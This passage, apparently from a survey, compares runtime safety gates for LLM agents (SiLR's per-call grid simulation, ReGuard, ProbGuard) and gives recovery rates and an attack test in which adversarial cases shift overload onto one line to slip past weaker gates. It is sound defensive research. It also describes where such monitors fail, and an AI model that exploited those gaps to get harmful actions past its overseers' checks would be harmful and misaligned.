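SiLR runs each proposed call on a copy of a grid simulator and compares the result with the current state. Let $S$ be the set of overloaded lines and $\sigma_i$ the size of the overload on line $i$. With primes for the state after the call, the new state is no worse if

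$$S' \subseteq S \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma'_i \le \sigma_i \ \text{ for every line } i.$$

If no line is overloaded after the call, the verdict is "pass" and the call goes ahead. If some lines are overloaded but the new state is no worse than the old one, the verdict is "safe progress" and the call also goes ahead. Otherwise SiLR rejects the call and the agent proposes another, with up to three proposals per step. In practice, each existing overload may grow by about 5 percent per step, because the available settings are coarse.

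The ordering treats each line separately because a total can hide a dangerous change. If two overloads change from 10 and 10 to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1, but one line is much closer to failing. Zhou and colleagues prove that any score that reduces a state to a single number has such gaps. Suppose only line A is overloaded in one state, by 2, while lines A and B are each overloaded by 0.9 in another. Moving from the first state to the second overloads a new line, and moving back more than doubles the overload on A, so the ordering rejects both moves. But any score rates one of the states no higher than the other, so a gate that forbids only increases in the score permits at least one of the moves.

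If the real grid reacts exactly as the copy did, a line that was not overloaded at the start never becomes overloaded, even if an attacker controls the language model. The guarantee is weaker for lines already overloaded, because an allowed increase of 5 percent per step compounds to 48 percent over the eight steps of the main test. The gate also does not guarantee recovery, because a call that changes nothing counts as safe progress.

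The main tests used Qwen3-14B. Zhou and colleagues ran three selected scenarios seven times each, then all 24 scenarios five times each.

| The gate allows a call if | Recovered, 3 scenarios | Recovered, 24 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No line is overloaded afterwards | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| The total overload rises by at most 5 percent | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
| No new line is overloaded | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
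| SiLR's full ordering holds | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

The gate based on the total did far better on the full set than on the three selected scenarios. In most of its failures, it accepted an early step that lowered the total, and the agent then got stuck with some overload left. Zhou and colleagues chose the 24 scenarios from a pool of 600 because a reference controller could fix them in several steps, so the perfect score doesn't apply to grids that are harder to fix.

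Checking each line's overload made little difference to ordinary recovery but reduced harmful steps under attack. In 120 cases constructed to shift the overload onto one line, the gate based on total overload allowed 43 harmful steps, the gate that checked only for new overloads allowed 11, and SiLR allowed none.

Without a gate, the agent recovered in only 1 of 21 runs, so rejections seem to have helped it find better calls. In a separate experiment, the smaller Qwen3-8B recovered in 78 percent of runs on nine of the hardest scenarios without a gate, and in 84 percent after training with a reward based on SiLR's ordering. The 1 in 21 and 78 percent baselines are hard to reconcile, though the settings differed.

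SiLR also simulates only one call ahead. In the shopping cart example, it would have allowed the third removal, which led to a dead end, because that removal reduced the overspend. Avoiding such dead ends requires simulating several steps ahead or learning a value like ReGuard's.

### When the agent or its environment changes

| | ReGuard | ProbGuard | SiLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of predictions | A simulator during training | Recorded runs | A simulator at every call |
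| How far ahead | The rest of the run | The rest of the run | One call |
| New agent | Can keep the filter | Needs new recordings | Can keep the filter |
| New environment | Needs retraining | Needs new recordings | Needs an updated simulator |
| Reported cost | 66 to 150 GPU-hours of training | Under 50 ms per household check | 17.5 to 30 ms per check |

ProbGuard depends most on the agent because its probabilities describe the agent and its environment together. Recordings of an old model overstate the risk of a more careful replacement and understate the risk of a more reckless one. The monitor's warnings also change the agent's behaviour in ways the original recordings don't reflect. ReGuard's value assumes that the fallback policy takes over after the current action, so it doesn't depend on how the agent usually behaves. But it applies to one fixed safety rule, and Pandya and colleagues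 leave rules that change during use to future work.

Collecting recorded runs is not necessarily cheaper than building a simulator. Estimating how often an agent causes harm requires some runs in which it causes harm or comes close. A bank, for example, can't let an agent empty real accounts to collect such runs, so it would need a test environment anyway.

A simulator is most useful when a tool's effects are predictable but hard to work out, as in a power grid. Grid operators already calculate the effect of each change before they make it, so SiLR can reuse that calculation. For the assistant that sends money, a simulated bank could predict the balance after a transfer, but it isn't needed to enforce the daily cap because the running total already does that. For email, a simulator could confirm that a message would reach its recipient, but it could not predict what that person would do with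 a home address.
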